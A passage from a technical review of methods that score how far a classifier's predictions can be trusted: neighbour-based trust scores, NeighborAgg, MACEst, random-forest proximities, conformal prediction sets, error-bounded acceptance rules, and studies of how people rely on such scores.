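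In the worked example, the input at (5.5,5.5) lies among the B points, but the classifier assigns it to A. With the stray removed and $K = 2$, its similarities are 0.49 and 0.49 for B, and 0.002 and 0.001 for A. If neighbours predicted the correct class well in the validation data, the fitted weights will give A a low score, even if the classifier's confidence was 95%. If they predicted it poorly, the score will depend mostly on the classifier's output.

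Because of the exponential, NeighborAgg is more sensitive than the trust score to the scale of the features. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves a trust score unchanged but turns a similarity of 0.49 into 0.0008. For tabular data, Xiong and colleagues measure distances between the original features. If one column holds unscaled sums of money in the thousands, nearly all the similarities will be zero, leaving NeighborAgg with only the classifier's probabilities.

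The table gives the error AUROC for three tabular datasets: images of letters summarised as 16 numbers, satellite measurements of land (Landsat), and credit card customers who may default.

| Data | Classifier | Classifier's confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letters | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Letters | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
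| Landsat | Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Landsat | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| Landsat | Neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Card default | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Card default | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
| Card default | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

NeighborAgg beat the trust score in every row, by 2 to 10 percentage points. The table also provides mixed independent evidence about the trust score on unshifted tabular data. The trust score beat the classifier's confidence in only three of the nine rows. Two of those were for logistic regression, whose straight boundaries leave many errors for a neighbour method to find. For all three random forests, the trust score did worse than the forest's own confidence. These forests used scikit-learn's default settings, which by 2022 meant 100 trees instead of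 ten, so the result fits the suspicion that small forests made the trust score look better in 2018.

On images, NeighborAgg hardly improved on the trust score. Both had an error AUROC of 0.964 on MNIST, while NeighborAgg scored 0.915 against the trust score's 0.913 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.875 against 0.870 on CIFAR-10. Unlike in the ConfidNet tests, the trust score clearly beat softmax confidence on MNIST (0.905) and CIFAR-10 (0.837). Judging by the average precision that Xiong and colleagues report, their networks seem to have made considerably more errors than those in the ConfidNet tests, which would favour the trust score.

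The trust score has no weights to fit, whereas the number of weights in this method grows quickly with the number of classes. With five neighbours per class, the letters task needs about 5,400 weights, fitted on 2,000 validation examples. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and ten neighbours per class, would need about 13 million.

Xiong and colleagues also use NeighborAgg to look for wrong labels, which could help where the trust score's filter can't. They tried it on 1.3 million questions from the website Quora that people had marked as sincere or insincere. Their method guarantees that a correctly labelled example has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. At this setting it flags about 63,000 questions, but only an estimated 3% of the labels, or 39,000, are wrong. If that estimate is right, at least 24,000 of the flags are false alarms.

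### Turning distance into a probability

Unlike the trust score, *MACEst* estimates the probability that a prediction is right, based on the classifier's mistakes on similar examples and how far away those examples are. It takes these examples from labelled data that the classifier was not trained on, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on its training data.

For each class $c$, let $d_1, \dots, d_k$ be the distances to the $k$ nearest examples, closest first. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the classifier gets example $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The uncertainty for the class is

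$$u_c = a\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e_i}{d_i} + b\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{d_i}{i}$$

The first sum is large when the classifier has made mistakes close to the input, and the second when all the examples are far away. (The formula printed in the paper counts correct predictions, but the text describes a count of errors.) The method then divides each $u_c$ by the average over all classes, $\bar u$, and computes

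$$\text{confidence in class } c = \frac{e^{-u_c/\bar u}}{\sum_j e^{-u_j/\bar u}}$$

The method uses another set of labelled data to choose $a$ and $b$ so that the confidence is well calibrated. Testing requires a further set, so the data must be split four ways, and the paper recommends at least several thousand examples.

Suppose there are two classes, with $k = 2$ and $a = b = 1$. The predicted class has examples at distances 1 and 2, and the other class has examples at 4 and 5. If the classifier gets all four right, the uncertainties are 2 and 6.5, and the confidence in the prediction is 74%. If it gets the closest one wrong, the confidence drops to 68%. The trust score is 4 in both cases because it ignores whether the classifier got the neighbours right.

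The published description can't be complete. With positive $a$ and $b$, these formulas never give a class more than 88% confidence when there are two classes, or 25% when there are ten. But the paper reports well-calibrated confidence for a classifier of the ten digits that was right about 95% of the time, so the software presumably includes another scaling step.

Dividing by the average also brings back a weakness of the trust score. An input far from every class has almost the same uncertainty for each, so with two classes the confidence is close to 50%, as it is for an input midway between them. The probabilities are still sensible under distribution shift. As more noise was added to the test data, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 10%. *MACEst*'s average confidence fell with it, while four calibrated versions of the classifier's own confidence stayed near 50%.

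*MACEst* did not test whether its method finds errors better than the trust score does. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 on ordinary digits and 0.84 on random noise, so they order predictions in much the same way. *MACEst* mainly adds a number that users can read as a probability.

### Letting a random forest decide what is near

*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson, 2025) replaces distance with a measure taken from the classifier. Each tree in a random forest sorts inputs into small groups called leaves. For a new input, each tree divides one unit of weight among the training examples in the same leaf. A training example's proximity to the new input is its average weight over all trees. Because trees split on one feature at a time, changing a feature's units doesn't affect proximity, and features that the forest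 rarely uses have little effect on it.

Their method, RF-ICE, has two versions. The first estimates how often the forest is right near the input:

$$\text{expected classification rate} = \sum_j w_j\, r_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the proximity of training example $j$, and $r_j$ is 1 if the forest classifies that example correctly and 0 otherwise. To keep this fair, only trees that did not train on the example vote on its class. If an input has four neighbours with proximities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the forest misclassifies only the second, the score is 0.7.

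The second version, called conformity, does use a ratio between classes. It divides the $k$ highest proximities to the predicted class by the $k$ highest proximities to all the other classes. The predicted class is in the numerator because proximity is high for close examples, so a higher score is better, as with the trust score. Rhodes and colleagues took the idea from conformal prediction, the field in which Proedrou and colleagues used their ratio in 2002.

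They tested both versions on 72 datasets and measured the average accuracy as the forest rejects more and more of its least trusted predictions:

| Score | Average accuracy over all rejection rates |
|---|---|
| RF-ICE conformity | 0.965 |
| Conformity measure from 2010 | 0.964 |
| RF-ICE expected classification rate | 0.932 |
| Gap between the two highest class probabilities | 0.929 |
| Agreement between trees | 0.730 |

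The new ratio does not really improve on the 2010 one, but both perform much better than the gap in the forest's probabilities. Some of that lead may come from higher accuracy rather than better ranking, because the conformity ratio can also choose the predicted class. This would have raised the result if the tests used those choices. Rhodes and colleagues did not include the trust score in their comparison.

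The expected classification rate is only slightly better than the probability gap, perhaps because a vote weighted by these proximities reproduces the forest's own prediction. Neighbours chosen this way can show that the forest is unreliable in a region, but they provide little independent evidence against its predictions, much like neighbours in a network's penultimate layer.

### Replacing the training neighbours

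Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, don't look up any training examples. They assume that a large network's training data form small, separate clusters in feature space, each centred on a point they call a mode. To estimate the nearest mode for an input $x$ with predicted class $\hat y$, they search for a small change $\Delta$ that makes the network as confident as possible in $\hat y$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L(x + \Delta,\, \hat y) + \lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert_1$$

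$L$ is the usual training loss, and the second term penalises large changes to the pixels. The score is the cosine similarity between the network's features for $x$ and for $x + \Delta$. It is close to 1 if $x$ is already near a point where the network is very confident.

This method does not compare classes, so it cannot contradict the prediction. A network might confidently classify a dog as a cat, which is the kind of mistake the trust score is designed to catch. The search then moves the image towards a more typical cat. If the network already represents the image much as it represents cats, the image needs little change and gets a high score.

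On CIFAR-10, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 1.1% with TRUST. It was between 7.6% and 8.3% with two existing methods, ViM and several versions of SIRC, on what seems to be the same network. Ranking predictions at random would give 7.9%, the network's error rate, so these baselines apparently ranked them no better than chance. That is hard to believe of SIRC, which builds on softmax confidence. Corbière and colleagues had measured 1.3% for softmax confidence alone on the same dataset, with a different network. Harikumar and Rana criticise the trust score for depending on the training data's high-density regions, but the results include neither the trust score nor plain softmax confidence for this network.

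A fairer comparison uses a network trained with LogitNorm, a method that limits the size of the logits to reduce overconfidence. For that network, the average error rate was 0.9% without TRUST and 0.6% with it. The search can take several seconds per image on a GPU, but a shorter search may be enough. The experiments ran 10,000 steps, but the most trusted 60% of predictions were 99.62% accurate after ten steps, compared with 99.65% at the end.

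Sikar, Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, use a distance that takes much less computation. They average the softmax probabilities of all correctly classified training examples in each class, then measure how far a new prediction's probabilities lie from the average for its class. On the MNIST training images, accepting only predictions within 0.3 of that average kept 97.2% of the predictions and raised accuracy from 98.5% to 99.4%. They computed the averages from the same images, so these figures don't show how well the threshold would work on new data.

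This distance is almost the same thing as softmax confidence. The class averages lie very close to the corners of the space, where one class has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. If $p$ is the softmax confidence and there are $K$ classes, the distance $d$ to such a corner satisfies

$$(1-p)\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{K-1}} \;\le\; d \;\le\; (1-p)\sqrt{2}$$

With two classes, the two limits are equal, so the distance ranks predictions exactly as softmax confidence does. With ten classes, the distance is always between 1.05 and 1.41 times $1-p$, so the two rankings can differ somewhat, but Sikar and colleagues don't compare them to see whether using the distance helps.

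### Vision-language and language models

Users of a vision-language model such as CLIP may have no training set to search for neighbours. TrustVLM, a method by Dong and colleagues, needs only a few labelled images per class. It measures how similar an image is to its predicted class and adds this to CLIP's softmax confidence. It doesn't use the trust score's ratio, and other classes affect it only through the softmax confidence. Dong and colleagues say the trust score can perform poorly on high-dimensional or shifted data, but they did not test it.

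One labelled image per class was enough to improve on softmax confidence. On the flowers dataset, it raised the error AUROC to about 0.94, nearly as high as with sixteen images. The labelled images should resemble the test images, though. When Dong and colleagues took them from ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the score did slightly worse than softmax confidence (0.759 against 0.761). It did better than softmax confidence when the labelled images also came from ImageNet-A (0.792 against 0.767).

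No published method for language models appears to use the trust score's ratio. A free-text answer doesn't belong to one of a fixed set of classes, so there is no nearest other class to measure the distance to. The ratio could still work when a language model sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews, if the feature space separates them. *Trust in One Round* (2026) estimates confidence without using neighbours. It passes the question and the answer through a separate, smaller language model and fits a confidence model to patterns in the smaller model's internal activations. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) uses "trust score" to mean how much one model trusts another.

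### Neighbours, confidence or extra labels

The results for NeighborAgg suggest that the source of its gains depends on the task. On card defaults, it beat the trust score by 6 to 10 percentage points but the classifier's confidence by only 0.4 to 2.4, so most of its gain over the trust score probably came from the confidence. Its gains over the confidence may also be partly noise. Temperature scaling can't change the ranking when there are two classes, yet the reported AUROC for scaled and unscaled confidence differed by up to 0.5 points on this dataset. For logistic regression on letters, NeighborAgg beat the classifier's confidence by 14 points but the trust score by only 3, so the neighbours mattered most there.

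Xiong and colleagues fitted one version of NeighborAgg to the neighbours alone and another to the classifier's probabilities alone. The full method beat both on nearly all of seven tabular datasets, which is good evidence that each source adds useful information. The neighbours-only version generally beat the trust score too, but it uses both several neighbours per class and fitted weights, so it isn't clear which of these helped.

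Fitting weights to combine scores doesn't guarantee an improvement. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine softmax confidence with a centroid distance, but the combined score ranked predictions worse than confidence alone. The gap was largest when only the most confident 50% to 80% of predictions were accepted. One possible reason is that logistic regression is fitted to predict errors accurately on average, which doesn't necessarily give the best ranking. Dong and colleagues improved on softmax confidence without fitting any weights, but they used new information, namely labelled images and features from another model.

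Anyone with extra labelled data should also consider using it to improve the classifier. Dong and colleagues tried both, with these averages over ten datasets:

| Use of 16 labelled images per class | Accuracy | Error AUROC | Average error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 63.6% | 0.822 | 18.9% |
| To check predictions | 63.6% | 0.870 | 16.8% |
| To make and check predictions | 76.3% | 0.843 | 11.2% |

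Using the images for prediction as well made the remaining errors harder to find, but there were far fewer of them.

None of these studies reports the simplest combination, a logistic regression on the softmax confidence and the original trust score, fitted to the same validation data that NeighborAgg uses. If it did nearly as well, there would be little reason to learn NeighborAgg's thousands of weights.

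## From a score to a decision

A hospital that computes a trust score for each scan still has to decide whether to accept the prediction, send the scan to a doctor, or list several possible diagnoses. The score can help it choose, but it needs labelled data to find out how often predictions with a given score are right.

### What a score of 2 means

A trust score of 2 doesn't correspond to any fixed chance that the prediction is right. That chance depends on the classifier, the feature space and how common each class is. Take the ordinary model from earlier, which was right on 900 of 1,000 predictions and had 150 trust scores below 1. Counting its errors on labelled data might give this:

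| Trust score | Predictions | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 150 | 60 | 60% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 300 | 11 | 96% |
| Above 2 | 250 | 4 | 98% |

For this model, a score of 2 would correspond to an accuracy of about 97%. On another dataset, the same score could correspond to 70%, and computing scores from network features instead of raw inputs would require a new count.

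A percentile doesn't solve this problem. A prediction at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90% of the others, which gives its place in the ranking but not its chance of being right. The results that Gogulapati reports for ShiftGuard illustrate the difference. The network was right on 92.92% of 10,000 test images. Ranking its predictions by entropy, with the most certain at the top, gives these accuracies:

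| Percentile of the prediction | Share correct |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 57% |
| 10 to 20 | 82% |
| 20 to 30 | 94.5% |
| 30 to 50 | 98% |
| 50 to 100 | 99.8% |

A prediction at the 40th percentile was right about 98% of the time. With a much weaker classifier, even a prediction at the 90th percentile could be right less than 90% of the time.

Forcing the score into a fixed range doesn't turn it into a probability either. Pachetti, Del Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Conditional Learning*, find the trust score hard to interpret because it has no upper limit. They needed a reliability score for a model that recognises eight pieces of equipment for resuscitating newborns from five example images of each. They invert the ratio, so that 0 is best and 1 means halfway between two classes. A trust score of 2 becomes 0.5, which still isn't a probability. The average score correctly identified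 the three items the model recognised least well, but the score marked too many individual predictions as unreliable.

### The objection to the word "trust"

A NeurIPS reviewer cautioned Jiang and colleagues against calling the score "trust," citing a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See. The article defines trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. The score is a ratio of distances and does not depend on the person using it. The reviewer also doubted that users could tell from the number whether to rely on the classifier. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still thought the paper was "onto something interesting" but had not explained the ranking's purpose from a human perspective. The published version cites Lee and See but keeps the name.

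*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on people who make decisions with AI, supports the reviewer's distinction. It treats trust as a subjective measure and reliance as observable behaviour, such as how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. A trust score measures neither, so "neighbour agreement score" would have been a more accurate name, though the objection to the name doesn't make the ranking of predictions less useful.

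### Deciding which predictions a person checks

Jiang and colleagues suggest both showing trust scores to users and using them to choose which decisions go to a human operator. The second use avoids most of the reviewer's objection, because nobody has to interpret the number. If doctors can check 200 of the day's 1,000 scans, the hospital can send them the 200 with the lowest scores, without showing them the scores.

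If each scan needs a decision when it arrives, the hospital has to set a threshold in advance. It could compute scores for a held-out set, which needs no labels, and refer any new scan that scores below that set's 20th percentile. With 500 held-out scans, the hospital would usually refer between about 16% and 24% of new scans in the long run, as long as they resemble the held-out ones.

*AdaSwitch3D*, a system that outlines breast tumours on MRI scans, uses a threshold of this kind. Its score, which is not a trust score, combines the system's confidence with the agreement between two candidate outlines, with weights the researchers chose by judgement. They set the threshold to refer 20% of the validation cases. They describe the score as a way to prioritise review, and say its relationship to failure still has to be tested. That caution is sensible, because a fixed referral rate limits the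 doctors' workload but not the number of errors among the accepted cases.

Seldon suggests a narrower use, which is to flag a prediction when its trust score falls below a chosen value and conflicts with the model's own probabilities. This would direct attention to wrong predictions to which the model gave high probability.

### Turning a score into an acceptance rule

To limit the errors among accepted predictions, the hospital needs labelled data that neither the classifier nor the trust score has used. Suppose the 1,000 predictions in the first table are such data, and the hospital wants an error rate of at most 5%. It considers four rules:

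| Accept if the trust score is | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound, one rule | Upper bound, all four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Above 1.5 | 550 | 15 | 2.7% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| At least 1 | 850 | 40 | 4.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Anything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 11.7% | 12.3% |

The observed rate could be low by luck, so the hospital should use an upper bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound for $k$ errors among $m$ accepted predictions is the error rate $U$ that solves

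$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} U^i (1-U)^{m-i} = \delta$$

If the true error rate were $U$, a sample with $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability $\delta$. The fifth column uses $\delta = 0.05$, which is correct if the hospital chose one rule before looking at the labels. If it picks the best-looking rule afterwards, chance could have made any of the four look better than it is. The last column accounts for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of rules.

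The hospital could therefore accept predictions with scores above 1.5 and refer the other 45% of scans. It would refer far fewer if it accepted every prediction with a score of at least 1. The observed error rate for those predictions is also below 5%, but a true rate of 6% is still consistent with the data.

The bound holds with 95% confidence for the long-run error rate on scans from the same source. It doesn't apply to any one scan, and it may no longer hold if the hospital buys a new scanner. The bound doesn't require a good score, but with a poor one the hospital can accept fewer predictions.

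### ShiftGuard

Gogulapati used this procedure to compare five scores for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: softmax confidence, entropy, distance to the predicted class's centroid, and two logistic regressions that combined them. The trust score is a different measure from the centroid distance, and Gogulapati names it as one of the stronger distance measures that future work should test the same way.

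Each score had 21 candidate thresholds, which Gogulapati fixed on separate data, and there were three sizes of calibration set. That makes 315 rules, so $\delta$ was $0.05/315$, or about 0.00016. The last three columns show the share of test images that the best certified rule accepted for a 5% error target:

| Score | Error AUROC | 250 calibration images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
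| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% |
| Centroid distance | 0.822 | None | None | 61.96% |
| All three | 0.881 | None | 67.67% | 80.61% |

Adding the distance worsened the ranking and reduced the number of images the system could accept. Resampling the test images put the loss in AUROC between 0.035 and 0.049, so the choice of test images doesn't explain the loss. But the experiment used only one dataset and one trained network, and another training run might give a different result.

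With 1,000 calibration images, the upper bound on the entropy rule's error rate was 4.03%, but its error rate on the test images was 2.05%. Much of this gap comes from making the bound hold for 315 rules at once. The rule accepted 846 calibration images with 15 errors, and the bound for a single rule fixed in advance would have been about 2.7%. Someone who chooses a score and a few thresholds in advance could therefore accept more predictions with the same data.

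The results for 250 images depend partly on luck. At this strict $\delta$, certifying a 5% target requires at least 171 accepted images, even with no errors. The entropy rule accepted 178 and made no errors. Given its 0.65% error rate on the test images, the chance of that was only about one in three. One error would have raised the bound to about 6%, above the target. With a different 250 images, the confidence-based scores could easily have failed as well.

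### Prediction sets

A system can list every plausible class instead of accepting or referring a single prediction. Conformal prediction builds such lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In conformal prediction, coverage means how often the set contains the true class, not the share of predictions accepted.

One common version gives each class a score equal to the total probability of the classes ranked above it. If a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the scores are 0, 0.6 and 0.9. The threshold is then, say, the 90th smallest of the true classes' scores on 99 labelled images. The prediction set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold, so a threshold of 0.85 includes cat and dog but not fox.

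This works because the new image is of the same kind as the 99 others, so the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The network's probabilities don't need to be accurate, although poor ones lead to larger sets.

The 90% coverage is an average over all inputs. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients. If the sets always contain the right diagnosis for those patients and never contain it for the others, coverage is 90%, but the sets fail in the hard cases, where a doctor needs them. No method can guarantee useful sets with 90% coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

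Kaur and colleagues found that standard sets miss the true class most often when the network is confident and wrong. If the network gives a dog a 0.97 probability of being a cat, the score for "dog" is at least 0.97. That is above the threshold of 0.85, so the set excludes "dog". Coverage also fell as the true class ranked lower in the network's list.

### Adding the trust score

The rank of the true class would show where the sets need to be larger, but it is unknown for a new input. Kaur and colleagues used the trust score instead, since Theorem 4 links low scores to disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier. They measured distances in the penultimate layer and skipped the filter. The rank correlation between trust score and true-class rank was −0.53 on ImageNet but only −0.29 on Places365-LT, a collection of scene photographs.

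Their method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on both softmax confidence $c$ and trust score $t$:

$$g(c,t) = \sum_{i+j \le 5} \beta_{ij}\, c^i\, t^j$$

They fit the 21 coefficients by quantile regression. For 90% coverage, the loss function penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so about 90% of the true-class scores fall below the fitted threshold. If the threshold rises to 0.98 when confidence is high and the trust score is low, the set for the misclassified dog can include "dog".

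Their formal guarantee of 90% coverage for each combination of a confidence range and a trust score range looks too strong as stated. The functions it relies on add separate terms for the two, which ensures coverage within each confidence range and within each trust score range, but not within every combination. The experiments use the polynomial instead, so coverage is only approximate within any of these ranges or combinations.

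Kaur and colleagues sorted the test images into groups by confidence and by the rank of the true class, to measure coverage across different kinds of input. The coverage gap is the average difference between each group's coverage and 90%, in percentage points. In the datasets marked LT, some classes have over a thousand training images and others have only five. "Grouped" is a simpler version of the method that sets a separate threshold for each group of calibration images with similar confidence and trust scores.

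| Dataset | Coverage gap: standard | Grouped | Polynomial | Average set size: standard | Grouped | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 33.12 | 23.82 | 23.66 | 4.32 | 7.21 | 22.36 |
| ImageNet-LT | 19.92 | 18.27 | 17.09 | 50.35 | 46.63 | 58.64 |
| Places365 | 25.58 | 22.22 | 22.09 | 14.17 | 12.76 | 15.98 |
| Places365-LT | 13.23 | 11.75 | 11.75 | 43.46 | 38.54 | 37.07 |

The gap shrank on all four datasets, and on Places365-LT the sets shrank too. But on ImageNet the polynomial made the sets five times as large, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of them as not significantly larger. The grouped version closed nearly as much of the gap on ImageNet with sets a third that size. Some of the gap will always remain, because the predicted class has a score of 0 and is almost always in the set. Groups of correct predictions therefore have about 100% coverage,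 ten points above the target.

Set size also depends heavily on how one scores the classes. With a variant designed to produce smaller sets, the average size on ImageNet rose only from 3.03 to 5.82, with almost the same reduction in the gap. But the gap grew slightly with this variant on ImageNet-LT and Places365.

Kaur and colleagues did not test a threshold that depends on confidence alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the trust score.

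They also tested the method on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs covering 114 skin conditions, with far fewer images of dark skin than of light skin. The average coverage gap between skin types fell from 1.88 to 1.73 points, and coverage for the worst-served group rose from 86% to 87%. Without using skin type, the method did about as well as separate thresholds for each type. But the changes are about as large as the standard errors, and the average set grew from 27 conditions to 30, a list so long that a doctor would have little use for it.

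According to the paper, the method may not help where the trust score poorly predicts the true class's rank, and polynomials of degree higher than five make it considerably slower.

A system can also combine referral with prediction sets. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to set the size of their prediction sets. The first threshold could apply to a trust score, so that a doctor sees the most doubtful scans and the system offers a short list of possible diagnoses for the rest.

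### What people do with such evidence

There appears to be no published study in which people saw a trust score. Studies of confidence scores and nearest neighbours offer some clues to how they might react.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants who saw the AI's confidence score relied on the AI more when the score was higher. Without the score, they relied on it about equally at every confidence level. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, help from a model brought pathologists' diagnoses closer together when the model's confidence was high (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.81 against 0.73 without help), but made no difference when it was low. Pathologists who all follow the same wrong prediction also agree, so closer agreement isn't necessarily good.

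Trust scores might influence people in the same way, but they are harder to read. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an interface for classifying heartbeats that leaves out distances because the values would mean nothing to users. It shows the 50 nearest training heartbeats in order of similarity instead. Eleven physicians and three medical students agreed with 48% of the model's wrong predictions when they used this display, compared with 73% when they saw which parts of the signal most affected the model's prediction. They agreed with 70% of correct predictions with the first display and 64% with the second. This is encouraging, but each person saw only four wrong predictions per display.

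Showing people neighbours can also mislead them. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), people saw either the model's confidence or three neighbours from the predicted class. With neighbours, they spotted 63% of the wrong predictions on ImageNet, compared with 61% with confidence. On dog breeds, they spotted only 33% with neighbours, compared with 42% with confidence. Some breeds look so alike that examples of the wrong breed can make a mistake look convincing.

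Showing rival classes as well, which is closer to the idea behind the trust score, reduces this problem. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, asked 60 lay people whether a model had identified birds correctly. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and the other saw one from each of the model's five most likely species:

| | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
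|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22% | 49% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 91% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% |

The overall figures depend on the share of wrong predictions in the test, which was half. On the full test set, the model was right 88.6% of the time. If people behaved the same way there, their accuracy would be about 83% with the predicted species only and 76% with the rivals, so they would do better by accepting every prediction.

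On these figures, showing the rivals helps only if more than about 29% of the predictions are wrong, which is a good reason to show them only for predictions that a score has flagged. For the ordinary model described earlier, 40% of the predictions with a trust score below 1 were wrong. Computing the trust score also finds the nearest example of the predicted class and of its closest rival, so a reviewer could see both without a further search. No study has tested this combination, and flagged cases may be harder to judge than the random ones that Nguyen and colleagues used.

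Seeing the neighbours may also make a reviewer's judgement less independent. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, found that seeing an image's nearest neighbours helped people predict whether a classifier would label it correctly, but there were signs that it also changed how they labelled the image themselves. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion could ask its doctor for a diagnosis before showing the neighbours.
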